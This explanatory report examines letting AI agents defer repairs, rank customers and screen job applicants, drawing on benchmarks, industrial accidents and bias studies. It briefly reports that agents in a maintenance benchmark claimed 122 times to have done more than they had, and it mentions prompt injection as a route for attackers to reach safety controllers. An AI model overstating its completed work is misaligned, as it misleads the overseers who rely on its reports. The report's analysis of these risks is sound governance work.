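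Few plants have 300 pumps in the same condition. Plants also tend to replace a suspicious bearing before it fails, which is sensible but means nobody learns whether it would have failed. Public data don't help much. In *AssetOpsBench*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined a catalogue of 135 public industrial datasets and found only one with work orders or other information about operations. Just 53 mentioned how the equipment could fail, and most of those covered only one or two types of failure.

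Letting an agent defer repairs is riskier than letting it order them, because wrong deferrals are harder to notice. When an agent orders an unnecessary repair, a technician opens the pump and finds a healthy bearing. The plant has lost $20,000, but it knows about the mistake and can use it to improve the model. When an agent wrongly defers a repair at a true failure risk of 2%, the pump survives 98 times out of 100, and each time the deferral looks like a good decision. Fifty such deferrals would have a 36% chance of passing without a failure, and by then the plant might well consider giving the agent more freedom.

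An agent that ordered every possible repair would annoy staff, who would soon stop taking its warnings seriously, but this problem is easy to notice and fairly easy to correct.

### How agents do in maintenance tests

Patel and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM, built AssetOpsBench to test agents on this kind of work. Its 141 tasks are based on four chillers and two air-handling units in a data centre. The agents had access to 2.3 million sensor readings, 4,200 work orders covering 11 years and 53 records of how machines fail. A coordinating agent passed work to four specialist agents, one each for sensor data, types of failure, forecasts and work orders.

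One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use for the coming week. The power sensor had shown zero for six days because the chiller was off, so the right answer is that there isn't enough data for a forecast. An agent that overlooks this could produce a confident forecast anyway.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when the coordinator chose each step after seeing the result of the last one, but only 38% when it had to plan all the steps in advance. Two of the smaller models each completed 18 of 22 tasks on types of failure, but one completed only 2 of the 36 work-order tasks and the other only 7.

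The agents also made mistakes that would worry a maintenance manager more than a low score. In 122 cases they claimed to have done more than they had, and in 160 they failed to recover properly from an error. They also sometimes guessed when they should have asked. When the researchers let the specialist agents question the coordinator, the completion rate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from 59% to 66%. That model was also the main judge of the answers, which isn't ideal, although the researchers compared its judgments with those of human experts on 40 tasks.

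Those models date from early 2025, and newer tests give higher scores. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 99 tasks involving equipment such as bearings, motors, aircraft engines and batteries. The agents had 39 tools that run published engineering calculations. The best agent completed 80.8% of the tasks. Most failures were in planning, where the agent made valid tool calls in the wrong order or stopped too early. Scores fell by 21.3 percentage points when agents had to find the relevant data themselves.

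The average hides large differences between machines. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on how well test scores predict performance in real use, points out that PHMForge's success rate was 84.1% on bearings but 42.7% when the agent moved to motors. It also fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the request was vague, as operators' requests often are. Without the specialised tools, agents completed only 25% of the tasks. A plant that buys an agent because of the 80.8% success rate may therefore find that it performs much worse on motors.

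Li and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their correct answers come from algorithms that the agents can call. An agent may therefore be marked correct for running the right calculation, even if that calculation is wrong about a real machine. Only 20 of the 99 tasks ask for a judgment about costs or safety, and the researchers consider the answers to those less certain. Neither benchmark measures how often machines fail after an agent leaves them running, which is what a plant most needs to know before it lets an agent defer repairs.

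AssetOpsBench has since grown to 467 tasks. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), failures cluster in tasks where the agent must count across documents, combine several sources or work out how machines depend on each other. The last weakness could make it dangerous to let an agent defer repairs. For example, it might postpone repairing a standby pump that hasn't run for a year without realising that the main pump it backs up has a vibrating bearing.

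### Agents that write and agents that act

In practice, language-model agents seem to work mostly on maintenance records and schedules. IBM's maintenance software, Maximo, now has a connection that lets agents use its functions, which Li and colleagues cite as one of the first of its kind. Patel and colleagues' agents solved nearly all of 42 extra test tasks taken from a live system that uses work orders to assess equipment health, but they completed only 26.7% of 15 tasks about faults in a metro train's compressor.

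*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about work orders by writing and running its own code. This approach is flexible, but in AssetOpsBench, agent-written code failed more often than ready-made tools did.

An agent that is only allowed to draft work orders can still defer a repair by not drafting one. The planner who orders the parts and the technician who looks at the machine each have a chance to catch a badly drafted work order, but neither will see one that was never drafted. The plant therefore needs a list of every anomaly the agent examined and decided not to write up, with the agent's reasons.

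The best-known systems that act on equipment are older and don't use language models. In 2018 Google let a machine-learning system run the cooling in some of its data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations to the operators. Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors and chose settings to save energy. The data centre's control system checked the settings against its limits before applying them, and operators could take back control at any time. Google reported energy savings of about 30%. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a learning system control part of a chemical plant for 35 days.

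Both systems adjusted machines that were already running within known limits, which is easier to supervise than a decision to delay a repair. Well-documented examples of a language-model agent stopping or restarting critical machinery on its own are hard to find.

### A shutdown system the agent can't reach

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations already have systems that automatically stop equipment in an emergency. If the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed limit, a protective shutdown system closes a valve or cuts the power, whatever the ordinary control system is doing. The shutdown system usually has its own sensors, controller and valves. IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industries, requires it to be separate enough that the ordinary controls can't compromise it.

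For example, suppose the ordinary controls let the pressure get dangerously high once every ten years, and the shutdown system fails to respond one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If instead one in ten of the control failures also disables the shutdown system, perhaps because both rely on the same broken sensor, the yearly chance of an accident is 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 1.1%. That is one accident about every 92 years.

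Software that optimises a process makes this separation more important. An agent told to increase output will tend to run the plant closer to its limits, because output is often highest there. If it can also raise those limits or bypass the shutdown during a repair, one misunderstanding can both cause the danger and remove the protection against it. The separation must also hold against hackers. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where staff had left a physical key in the position that allowed reprogramming. An agent with access to such controllers would give attackers another way in, through prompt injection.

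An agent can weaken a shutdown system by postponing its tests, even if the agent isn't connected to the system. A shutdown valve may do nothing for years, so a fault stays hidden until somebody tests the valve or needs it. The average probability that the valve won't work is roughly its rate of hidden failures multiplied by half the time between tests. With 0.02 failures a year and a yearly test, that is 0.02 × 1/2, or 1%. If an agent trying to reduce downtime stretches the interval to three years, the probability triples to 3%, with no visible change in the plant's daily performance.

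The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 shows what can happen when both layers fail. A gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol, so the level shown in the control room stopped rising. A separate switch failed to cut off the flow when the tank was full because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the right position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. British regulators later found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in the previous three and a half months. An agent that read every maintenance note might have noticed that pattern, which is a good reason to let agents read the notes, although agents in AssetOpsBench did badly at counting events across documents.

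In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by America's CISA and its Australian counterpart, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers language models and agents as well as older machine learning. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they may be unreliable or make up information.

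The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. If the AI performs badly, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should remain able to run the equipment without AI and know how to check the AI's output against another sensor or their own senses. Where possible, the plant should send data to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. Logs should record the AI's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's.

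Most of this is sensible, and an agent that only drafts work orders can comply fairly easily. But the guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU's rules for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, and it includes little about keeping shutdown systems separate. In a worked example about predicting the failure of an industrial generator, CISA and its partners list only one risk, that the plant might replace equipment too early. Oddly, they omit the risk that the system misses a failing generator, even though elsewhere they tell operators to find out how often a system gives false negatives. A company that copied the example would guard against early replacement but not against a missed failure, which would cost more.

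### The signature before take-off

Aviation has stricter rules for returning a machine to service. In the United States, nobody may fly an aircraft after maintenance until an authorised person has approved its return to service. The maintenance record must describe the work and include the date, the person's signature and their certificate number. Under European rules, authorised staff may issue a certificate of release to service only after verifying that the maintenance organisation has properly carried out all the work ordered, and only if no known problem endangers the flight.

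An agent could prepare nearly all of this paperwork and check that the part numbers match and the right tests appear in the record. It can't sign, because it holds no certificate or licence. The person who signs could lose their licence, so they have a strong reason to look at the aircraft, and they can refuse to sign if something seems wrong.

In the United States, though, the signature approves only the work described in the record, so it can't protect passengers from a crack that nobody looked for or a job that nobody wrote down. Manufacturing has the same weakness. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and that no record of the removal existed.

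Aviation's rules for deferring repairs are even more useful for a plant that uses an agent. Each airline has a minimum equipment list, approved by the regulator, of items that may be out of order when an aircraft flies. The list sets conditions and, for most items, a repair deadline, which for many items in the American system is 3, 10 or 120 days, depending on their category. If an item affects the safety of the flight and isn't on the list, the aircraft stays on the ground until the item is repaired.

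A chemical plant could write a similar list for its agent. The list might let the agent postpone greasing a ventilation fan by up to ten days, but never let it postpone a shutdown valve test. Engineers would then debate each deferral in advance, without a production manager waiting for an answer. The full aviation system would cost too much to use for every fan in a factory, but most plants have few enough critical machines that they could use it for those.

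### Three detectors before East Palestine

Thirty-eight cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the derailment to an overheated wheel bearing. The system that should have caught the overheating was a much older form of automation than an AI agent, but it also had to determine whether the train should stop or continue.

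The train passed three trackside detectors that measure bearing temperature. Norfolk Southern required crews to stop and inspect a bearing at least 170°F hotter than the surrounding air, and treated a difference above 200°F as critical.

| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing temperature above the surrounding air |
|---|---|---|
| Sebring | | 38°F |
| Salem | about 11 miles | 103°F |
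| East Palestine | about 19 miles | 253°F |

The third reading set off an alarm, and the crew was already slowing the train when it derailed. The reading at Salem had been too low to trigger an alarm to the crew, although surveillance footage showed a fire under the car as it passed through the town. NTSB investigators said the Salem detector did not measure the temperature accurately (Fortune, 2024). Staff at a central Norfolk Southern desk also reviewed detector readings, but nobody there warned the crew before the train reached East Palestine.

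The readings were more alarming as a series than individually. Between the first two detectors, the bearing had heated by about 6°F per mile. At that rate it would have passed 170°F roughly 11 miles after Salem, about eight miles before the next detector. Even someone who trusted the Salem reading could have worked out that the next warning might come late.

This is partly hindsight. Bearings don't heat up steadily, and a railway that stopped every train with a rising bearing temperature would stop many healthy ones. Still, the 170°F threshold depended on a judgment about how likely a failure was and how much a stop would cost. Norfolk Southern later agreed to pay $600 million to settle a class action over the derailment. If an unnecessary stop costs $20,000, a 1 in 30,000 chance of a disaster that expensive is enough to justify stopping. Such disasters are so rare that no model can reliably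 distinguish a risk of 1 in 30,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. When a failure could be this expensive, the company needs a fixed rule that errs on the side of stopping, rather than a decision based on an agent's estimate of the probability.

After the derailment, the largest American railways promised to install more detectors, an average of 15 miles apart, and to stop a train whenever a bearing was more than 170°F above the surrounding air. Neither promise clearly solves the problem at Salem, because an average of 15 miles still allows a gap of 19, and the 103°F reading there would still be too low to require a stop.

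An agent might do better by combining the trend with the camera footage and the distance to the next detector. But it would need permission to raise the alarm when the reading is below the limit, and a dispatcher would need to take the warning seriously. It should not have permission to cancel an alarm because the trend looks reassuring.

### Who may postpone a repair

An agent can safely have more freedom to raise concerns about critical equipment than to dismiss them. It can collect readings, ask for a second measurement, order an inspection that doesn't interrupt work, and draft a work order. For a machine whose failure would be cheap and harmless, such as an office fan, it can also choose the repair date, subject to later review.

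A qualified engineer should approve every deferral of a repair to critical equipment that the plant's list doesn't already allow. The approval should state when it expires and what reading cancels it, for instance 30 days or a vibration of 7 millimetres per second. The agent shouldn't be able to renew it. The engineer needs the raw readings and the number of past failures behind the failure estimate, since "0.7%, from one failure in 143 pumps" is a much better warning than "0.7%". The engineer should also see how many times the same repair has already been deferred.

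The agent rarely needs the power to stop a machine, because the shutdown system already does that when there is no time to ask anyone. Stopping a machine also isn't always safe. If the agent stops a cooling pump while the reactor keeps running, it may cause the accident it was trying to prevent. A plant that wants its agent to stop equipment should limit it to machines that engineers have confirmed are safe to stop, and have the control system check each command. The agent should have no access to the shutdown system's limits, bypasses or test dates.

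The accountable owner might be the head of maintenance, as long as the head of production can't overrule that person on safety. Production loses money on every stop and will usually have a good argument for waiting until the end of the month. The owner also needs a budget for opening some machines that the agent said could wait, because months without a breakdown don't show whether parts are wearing out. If technicians inspect 20 deferred pumps at the next planned shutdown and find six badly worn bearings, the owner should stop letting the agent defer repairs until someone finds out why it said those pumps could wait.

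## What happens when an agent decides which customers come first?

A company can't easily check what happened to the customers its agent ranked last, because many of them have gone elsewhere without saying why. The effects of postponed repairs are much easier to check, since a chemical plant can open the pumps and see how worn they are. Even so, ranking customers can look like a safe job for an agent, because it moves no money and anyone can reorder a queue in seconds.

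The agent uses the company's data on each customer, often including the message the customer has just sent, to assign a score or a place in the queue. Staff or other software then work through the list from the top. The order depends on the ranking target, which is the quantity the score is meant to predict. Companies seldom have data on what they want to know, so they use a stand-in, such as past spending in place of future loyalty.

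### What the list is for

A sales team usually ranks leads (possible buyers) by expected revenue. A hotel chain with a 10% chance of ordering 200 kettles at $60 each has an expected revenue of 0.1 × 200 × $60 = $1,200. A café with a 50% chance of ordering four has an expected revenue of $120, so the salesperson phones the hotel chain first.

An agent can rank customers in a service queue by their value to the company or by the urgency of their problem, and the two may give opposite orders. Ranking by value would put a customer who spends $5,000 a year and wants to change her delivery address ahead of one whose only purchase, a kettle, gave him an electric shock.

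An insurer might use an agent to read each claim's form and photographs, then either pay the claim quickly or send it to an investigator. Past claims are usually labelled false only if investigators found them to be false, so the labels depend on where investigators looked. Suppose two districts each produce 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false. Investigators check 500 claims in the first district and 100 in the second, and find 25 and 5 false ones. An agent that treats every unchecked claim as honest will rate the first district as five times as risky. It will then send even more of that district's claims to investigators, who will find more false ones there.

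Companies also offer discounts to some customers who might leave. (Such an offer is a personalised price, so the laws on personalised pricing may apply.) They should choose these customers by how much the discount would reduce their probability of leaving, rather than by how likely they are to leave. If a discount would reduce one customer's probability of leaving from 80% to 78% and another's from 30% to 15%, the company should offer it to the second customer, even though a ranking by risk would put the first one ahead.

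### A hundred answers for 120 callers

Suppose a support team can handle 100 calls a day and receives 80 from high-value customers and 40 from everyone else. If the agent always puts high-value customers first, the team answers all 80 of their calls the same day but only 20 of the other 40, so the backlog of other calls grows by 20 a day. After ten days the backlog is 200 calls, and a new caller in that group will wait ten days.

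The report on high-value customers shows every call answered the same day. The average wait for all customers also looks tolerable, but it leaves out the 200 people still waiting on day ten. That day, the team answers 80 calls that just came in and 20 calls from the second group that came in on day five, so the average wait is one day. Some of the people still waiting will give up, which makes the backlog look shorter.

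Without any ranking, the backlog would also reach 200 after ten days, but every new caller would wait two days. The priority rule made a third of the callers bear the whole shortage. It didn't cause the shortage, and changing the order of calls can't remove it. The company needs more staff, or an agent that can resolve 20 of the simple calls each day.

### Why low-ranked customers don't complain

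People in the slow queue know they are waiting, but not that others got through immediately. A café that no salesperson phoned doesn't even know it was on a list. People rarely think of their place in a queue as a decision about them, whether or not it legally counts as one, so few ask for a review.

The company's own data can make a bad ranking look accurate because it doesn't show what low-ranked customers would have spent if they had been served sooner. If the café buys its kettles elsewhere, the sales record shows a low-scoring lead that bought nothing, and the next version of the model learns to score cafés low. If a loyal customer stops ordering after ten days on hold, her record becomes that of a low-value customer, and the agent will rank her even lower if she calls again.

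### The health programme that ranked patients by cost

The best-known example of a bad ranking target comes from older prediction software in American health care. Care programmes there give extra help to patients with complex illnesses, but places are limited, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be.

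The researchers compared about 6,100 Black patients with 43,500 White patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. The software ranked Black patients too low because it predicted spending. The health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients because Black patients had less access to care.

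Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected for extra help. The researchers calculated that the share would be 46.5% if sicker Black patients just below the threshold replaced healthier White patients above it until the gap in health closed. Simply changing what the models predicted achieved less than this ideal. In models trained on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14% of the highest-scoring group when the models predicted cost and 27% when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. A later version, developed with the manufacturer to predict health as well as cost, reduced the bias by 84%.

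An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. The product covered 70 million patients a year, according to slides about the study on SCAN Health Plan's website. However, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the researchers examined it at only one hospital, so the bias may have been larger or smaller elsewhere.

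### Who gets to talk to a person

An agent that answers customers itself also raises the question of who gets a human reply. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence, from an August 2024 experiment on Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba sorted chats into standard problems that its language-model agent could attempt and problems that needed a person. It randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent on the standard chats while handling the rest themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent. Of the 680,676 chats in the data, 5.8% were standard enough for the agent.

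In those standard chats, the agent cut the average length by 16.8%, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Ratings for the supervising workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers had more attention to give them. Ratings across all chats didn't change significantly, so a manager who looked only at the overall average would have seen faster service and missed the drop in ratings for standard chats.

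Wang and colleagues then matched chats that the agent had started with similar chats that people had handled from the beginning:

| How the agent's chat went | Share of chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Software called in a worker because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change |
| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
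| Software called in a worker because the customer was upset | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |

The upset customers were also 6 percentage points more likely to contact the company again. The software usually detected their frustration late in the chat, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other handovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little chance of rescuing these chats. Pay may have contributed, since workers earned a fixed amount for each standard chat with no bonus for quality. The comparisons in the table are less reliable than the main experiment because chats were not randomly assigned to these outcomes and customers rated only 17% of chats. Newer agents would probably solve more problems, but they could still hand over an angry customer too late.

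A common rule is for the agent to hand the customer to a person when it is unsure of its answer. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. The rule works for hard questions, but it can miss a customer who is getting steadily angrier while the agent is confident, and even correct.

The British bank NatWest has built an agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments and sends each to the right team. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the agent on about 3,000 simulated customers based on real phone calls. With the best model, the agent classified cases 30.6% more accurately than the bank's old phone menu. In tests by the bank's specialists, the improvement was 16%. NatWest gives no accuracy figure for the menu, so outsiders can't work out how many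 customers the agent would still send to the wrong team.

When customers show signs of vulnerability, NatWest's agent stops and directs them to another channel, such as a specialist phone line. It detected more than 90% of the cases that needed this handover, but that could still mean it missed nearly one in ten. It also blocks messages that aren't in English, partly to stop attackers from manipulating it. A customer who has just lost her savings to fraud may well write in her first language, and NatWest doesn't describe what happens after the agent blocks such a message.

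### Would the agent give the same order twice?

Language models can also rank people somewhat arbitrarily. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues asked three small open models to compare pairs of homeless households and pairs of emergency patients. Sometimes a model put person A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No ranking can satisfy all three judgments, so the final order depends on how the software resolves the contradiction.

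The researchers measured this with a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of circles divided by the largest possible number. Thirty people can produce at most 1,120 circles, so a model that produces 112 of them has a coefficient of 0.9. They also ran each ranking twice and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs put in the same order minus the share put in a different order. If two runs agree on 90% of pairs and disagree on 10%, tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

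A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Meta's Llama produced the fewest circles in all four datasets, but Alibaba's Qwen gave the most stable lists in all four and the most circles in three. Larger models may be more consistent. A company should run both checks before it uses an agent's ranking, but neither can detect a system that is biased in the same way every time, such as a program that ranks patients strictly by predicted cost.

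### Customers who need more time

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, pays particular attention to vulnerable customers. Anyone can become vulnerable, for example through illness, bereavement, money trouble or difficulty with technology. According to Deloitte, research for the FCA's review of how firms treat these customers found that 44% of them had a bad experience with a financial firm, compared with 33% of other customers. Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers* reports that the review also looked at how 29 firms monitor what happens to these customers, and that most could not show that they did so effectively or acted on what they found.

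Vulnerable customers may take longer to explain a problem, so a ranking that rewards short or profitable calls will tend to put them last. An agent could help by identifying them sooner. The FCA praised a firm that used AI to search call recordings for signs of vulnerability, according to Linklaters, a law firm. In October 2026 the regulator published examples of how firms use AI. One firm keeps a live list of signals that its chatbot uses to identify customers who may need to speak to a person, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. The regulator's examples of poor practice included excluding vulnerable customers by default. Sending them to a specialist phone line is good practice if staff answer promptly, but amounts to exclusion if the line has a ten-day backlog.

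The FCA is applying its existing Consumer Duty rather than proposing new rules. The duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It covers automated decisions as well as human ones, including those made by tools that sort insurance claims, according to the law firm TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026). There is little published evidence on how well agents sort claims. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

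Some companies have gone back to using people for customer service. The Swedish payments company Klarna once promoted its chatbot as able to do the work of hundreds of human agents. In 2025 it began recruiting human service staff again, and its chief executive acknowledged that relying on the chatbot to cut costs had gone too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Klarna still uses automation for routine questions and keeps people for complicated ones. That division seems sensible, as long as customers with complicated problems can reach a person.

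### When ranking is fair

When more people call than a team can answer at once, it has to rank them somehow. First come, first served can be a cruel rule because waiting harms some people more than others, which is why emergency departments rank patients. Suppose a customer with a stolen card loses $100 for every hour she waits, and her call takes ten minutes. Another customer has a five-minute question about a statement, and waiting costs him $6 an hour in wasted time. She loses about $8 if the bank answers him first, while he loses $1 if it answers her first.

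This argument supports ranking customers by what each stands to lose from waiting, if the agent can judge that reasonably well. It also assumes the team can answer everyone within a few days, so a low rank means a delay rather than a refusal. That assumption is false for the team that has 120 callers but can answer only 100.

Ranking by customer value needs a different justification. A company can fairly sell faster support at a published price, much as it sells express delivery. A secret ranking by past spending is harder to defend, especially at a bank or insurer that customers can't easily leave in the middle of a problem.

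### A limit on the wait

The ranking needs an owner, perhaps the head of customer service, who approves its target and any change to it. An agent can then reorder the queue without approval for each case, because people can easily correct most mistakes if they find them in time. The agent should not be able to refuse an insurance claim or close a complaint just because it ranks low. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which introduces a test for complaint-handling agents, strongly discourages fully automated handling without human oversight and safeguards for customers.

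The owner should set a maximum wait for all callers, after which a call goes to the front whatever its score. If the support team adopts a limit of two days, within a week it will have to answer 40 calls a day from the second group, which leaves room for only 60 of the 80 high-value callers. The limit adds no capacity, but managers will now see the shortage in the figures they watch, and somebody will probably fund more staff.

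A test of the agent should count urgent cases ranked too low separately from other mistakes. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) scores how models rank support tickets, and it still gives a model about 70 points out of 100 for ranking an urgent ticket one level too low. With that scoring, an agent could have a good average even if it left the man with the dangerous kettle waiting until tomorrow.

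The owner also needs data on waiting times, handovers and outcomes for different groups of customers. If the company doesn't know who belongs to which group, it can send the agent test messages that differ in one respect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) used this method on Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in English dialects that minority groups speak, and typing errors widened the gap. Outsiders can use the method too, because it only requires the ability to send messages.

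Reviewers can fall behind just as support teams do. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a disaster in which agents allocated hospital beds among pairs of patients who differed only in a detail such as nationality or religion. Separate auditing agents missed 18% of the biased outcomes when they had time to review every case and 44% when they were overloaded, mainly because they never reached a third of the biased cases. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first, including refusals, raised the share of biased cases they reached from 66% to 92%. The main experiment produced only 70 biased cases with auditors present, all from one older model, so the exact percentages matter less than the reason for the misses.

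The hardest errors to find are among customers who never got a chance to buy or complain. If the agent tells the sales team to ignore 1,000 leads a month, the team should phone 50 of them at random. If the agent gave each a 1% chance of buying and five of the 50 buy, the ranking is badly wrong. If the ranking is right, the calls will mostly waste a salesperson's time, and a sales manager who is behind on a target will want to skip them. The owner therefore needs the authority to insist on the calls.

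## May an agent hire, schedule or dismiss people?

An agent's mistake may cost a worker his income, and changing employers is much harder than buying from another shop after a long wait. In a 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 90% of American managers said they already had at least one software tool for managing people, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*. Most of these tools are probably older automation, since few respondents in McKinsey's survey were scaling AI agents in human resources.

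### Shifts and journeys

Suppose the kettle shop's warehouse has 40 workers. An agent forecasts next week's orders, publishes a rota and messages people to find a replacement when someone is ill. Scheduling software has drafted rotas for years, usually for a manager to edit. Ride-hailing companies' software offers each journey to a driver within seconds, and nobody checks the choice.

One bad shift does little harm, since the worker can ask for a swap. But if an agent trying to avoid overstaffing cuts two hours a week from the schedule of someone who earns $20 an hour, she loses $2,080 a year, although nobody decided to cut her pay.

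Uber faces a Dutch collective claim over losses of this kind. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim by the foundation that brought it, alleges that Uber's software allocates journeys and sets drivers' pay without human involvement. The consultancy Oxera estimated for the foundation that 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7% had lost an average of £5,337. These are a claimant's preliminary figures. The drivers may not be typical, because the data come from those who requested their own records, and their earnings may have fallen for other reasons, such as competition from new drivers.

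A few places limit changes to the rota, whether a person or an agent makes them. Oregon requires large retailers, hotels and restaurants to publish schedules 14 days ahead and to pay extra for most later changes. Using an agent to revise the rota every hour to match orders would soon become expensive there.

### When a score starts to decide

Performance scores also predate language models. *Automated Processing of Data on Work Performance and Employee Evaluation* (Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak, 2023) examines how Amazon scored warehouse workers in Poland against productivity and quality quotas. A language-model agent could combine such scores with emails, chat logs and customer comments, and write the annual review.

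Such a score can begin to determine someone's work or pay without the worker noticing. Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that operated in London, gave its drivers a "fraud probability score" and an "earnings profile". According to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, automated systems then used both to allocate work and set pay. (The headline is wrong about the ruling, which concerned drivers' data.)

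Bad luck can also greatly affect scores. Suppose 95% of a driver's passengers give five stars and 5% give one star, so her long-run average is 4.8. Over 50 journeys, she has a 3.8% chance of receiving at least six one-star ratings, which would bring her average below 4.6. Among 1,000 equally good drivers, about 38 would fall below 4.6. A company that uses the score to decide whom to retrain will waste a little money on these drivers, but one that closes accounts automatically will dismiss them.

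### The 380 applications nobody reads

Suppose 400 people apply to run the warehouse, and an agent scores each of them. A recruiter reads the 20 highest-scoring applications and picks five people to interview. In practice the agent has rejected the other 380 people, although officially it only makes recommendations. The recruiter couldn't have disagreed with any of those rejections because she never opened the applications.

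A small bias in an agent's scores does more damage when the shortlist is short. Suppose half of 400 applicants are over 40, the two age groups are equally qualified, and fair scores in each group would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The agent marks older applicants down by 2 points, too little for anyone to notice in a single application. The top 20 will then contain about 12 younger applicants and 8 older ones. Older applicants are therefore selected at about 67% of the rate for younger ones, and American regulators have traditionally treated anything below 80% as a sign of discrimination. If the recruiter read the top 200 instead, she would see about 108 younger applicants and 92 older ones, a ratio of 85%.

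More than 80% of US employers use AI in recruiting or screening "in some capacity", according to court filings in the case against Workday (described below) cited in Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). That could include a tool that only books interviews, but newer products do more. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, for example, searches for candidates, compares them with the job's requirements and drafts messages to them, and the recruiter chooses whom to pursue.

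### How fairly do language models rank applicants?

Researchers usually test this by giving a model similar résumés under different names. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly varied names and qualifications. Overall, the models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but Black men lower scores than similarly qualified White men. At a given cut-off score, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

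Human recruiters are a low standard to compare the models against. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively White names. The two studies measure different things, and some of those companies may have used screening software themselves. Still, the models' bias looks about as large as the bias employers hope to remove.

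Other experiments found different biases. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) had 22 models choose between a résumé with a man's name and one with a woman's for 70 professions, then swapped the names so that each résumé appeared under both. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They also chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time. An employer can easily test for this order bias by repeating the comparison with the candidates reversed.

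Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that realistic details in hiring prompts can create a bias that simpler tests miss. When they added a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of women and Black applicants. Telling the models not to discriminate didn't reliably reduce the bias. Changing the models' internal calculations did, but a company that rents a model over the internet can't normally do that.

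A model that screens applicants may also favour those who used it to write their résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants whose résumés were written by the model that judged them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

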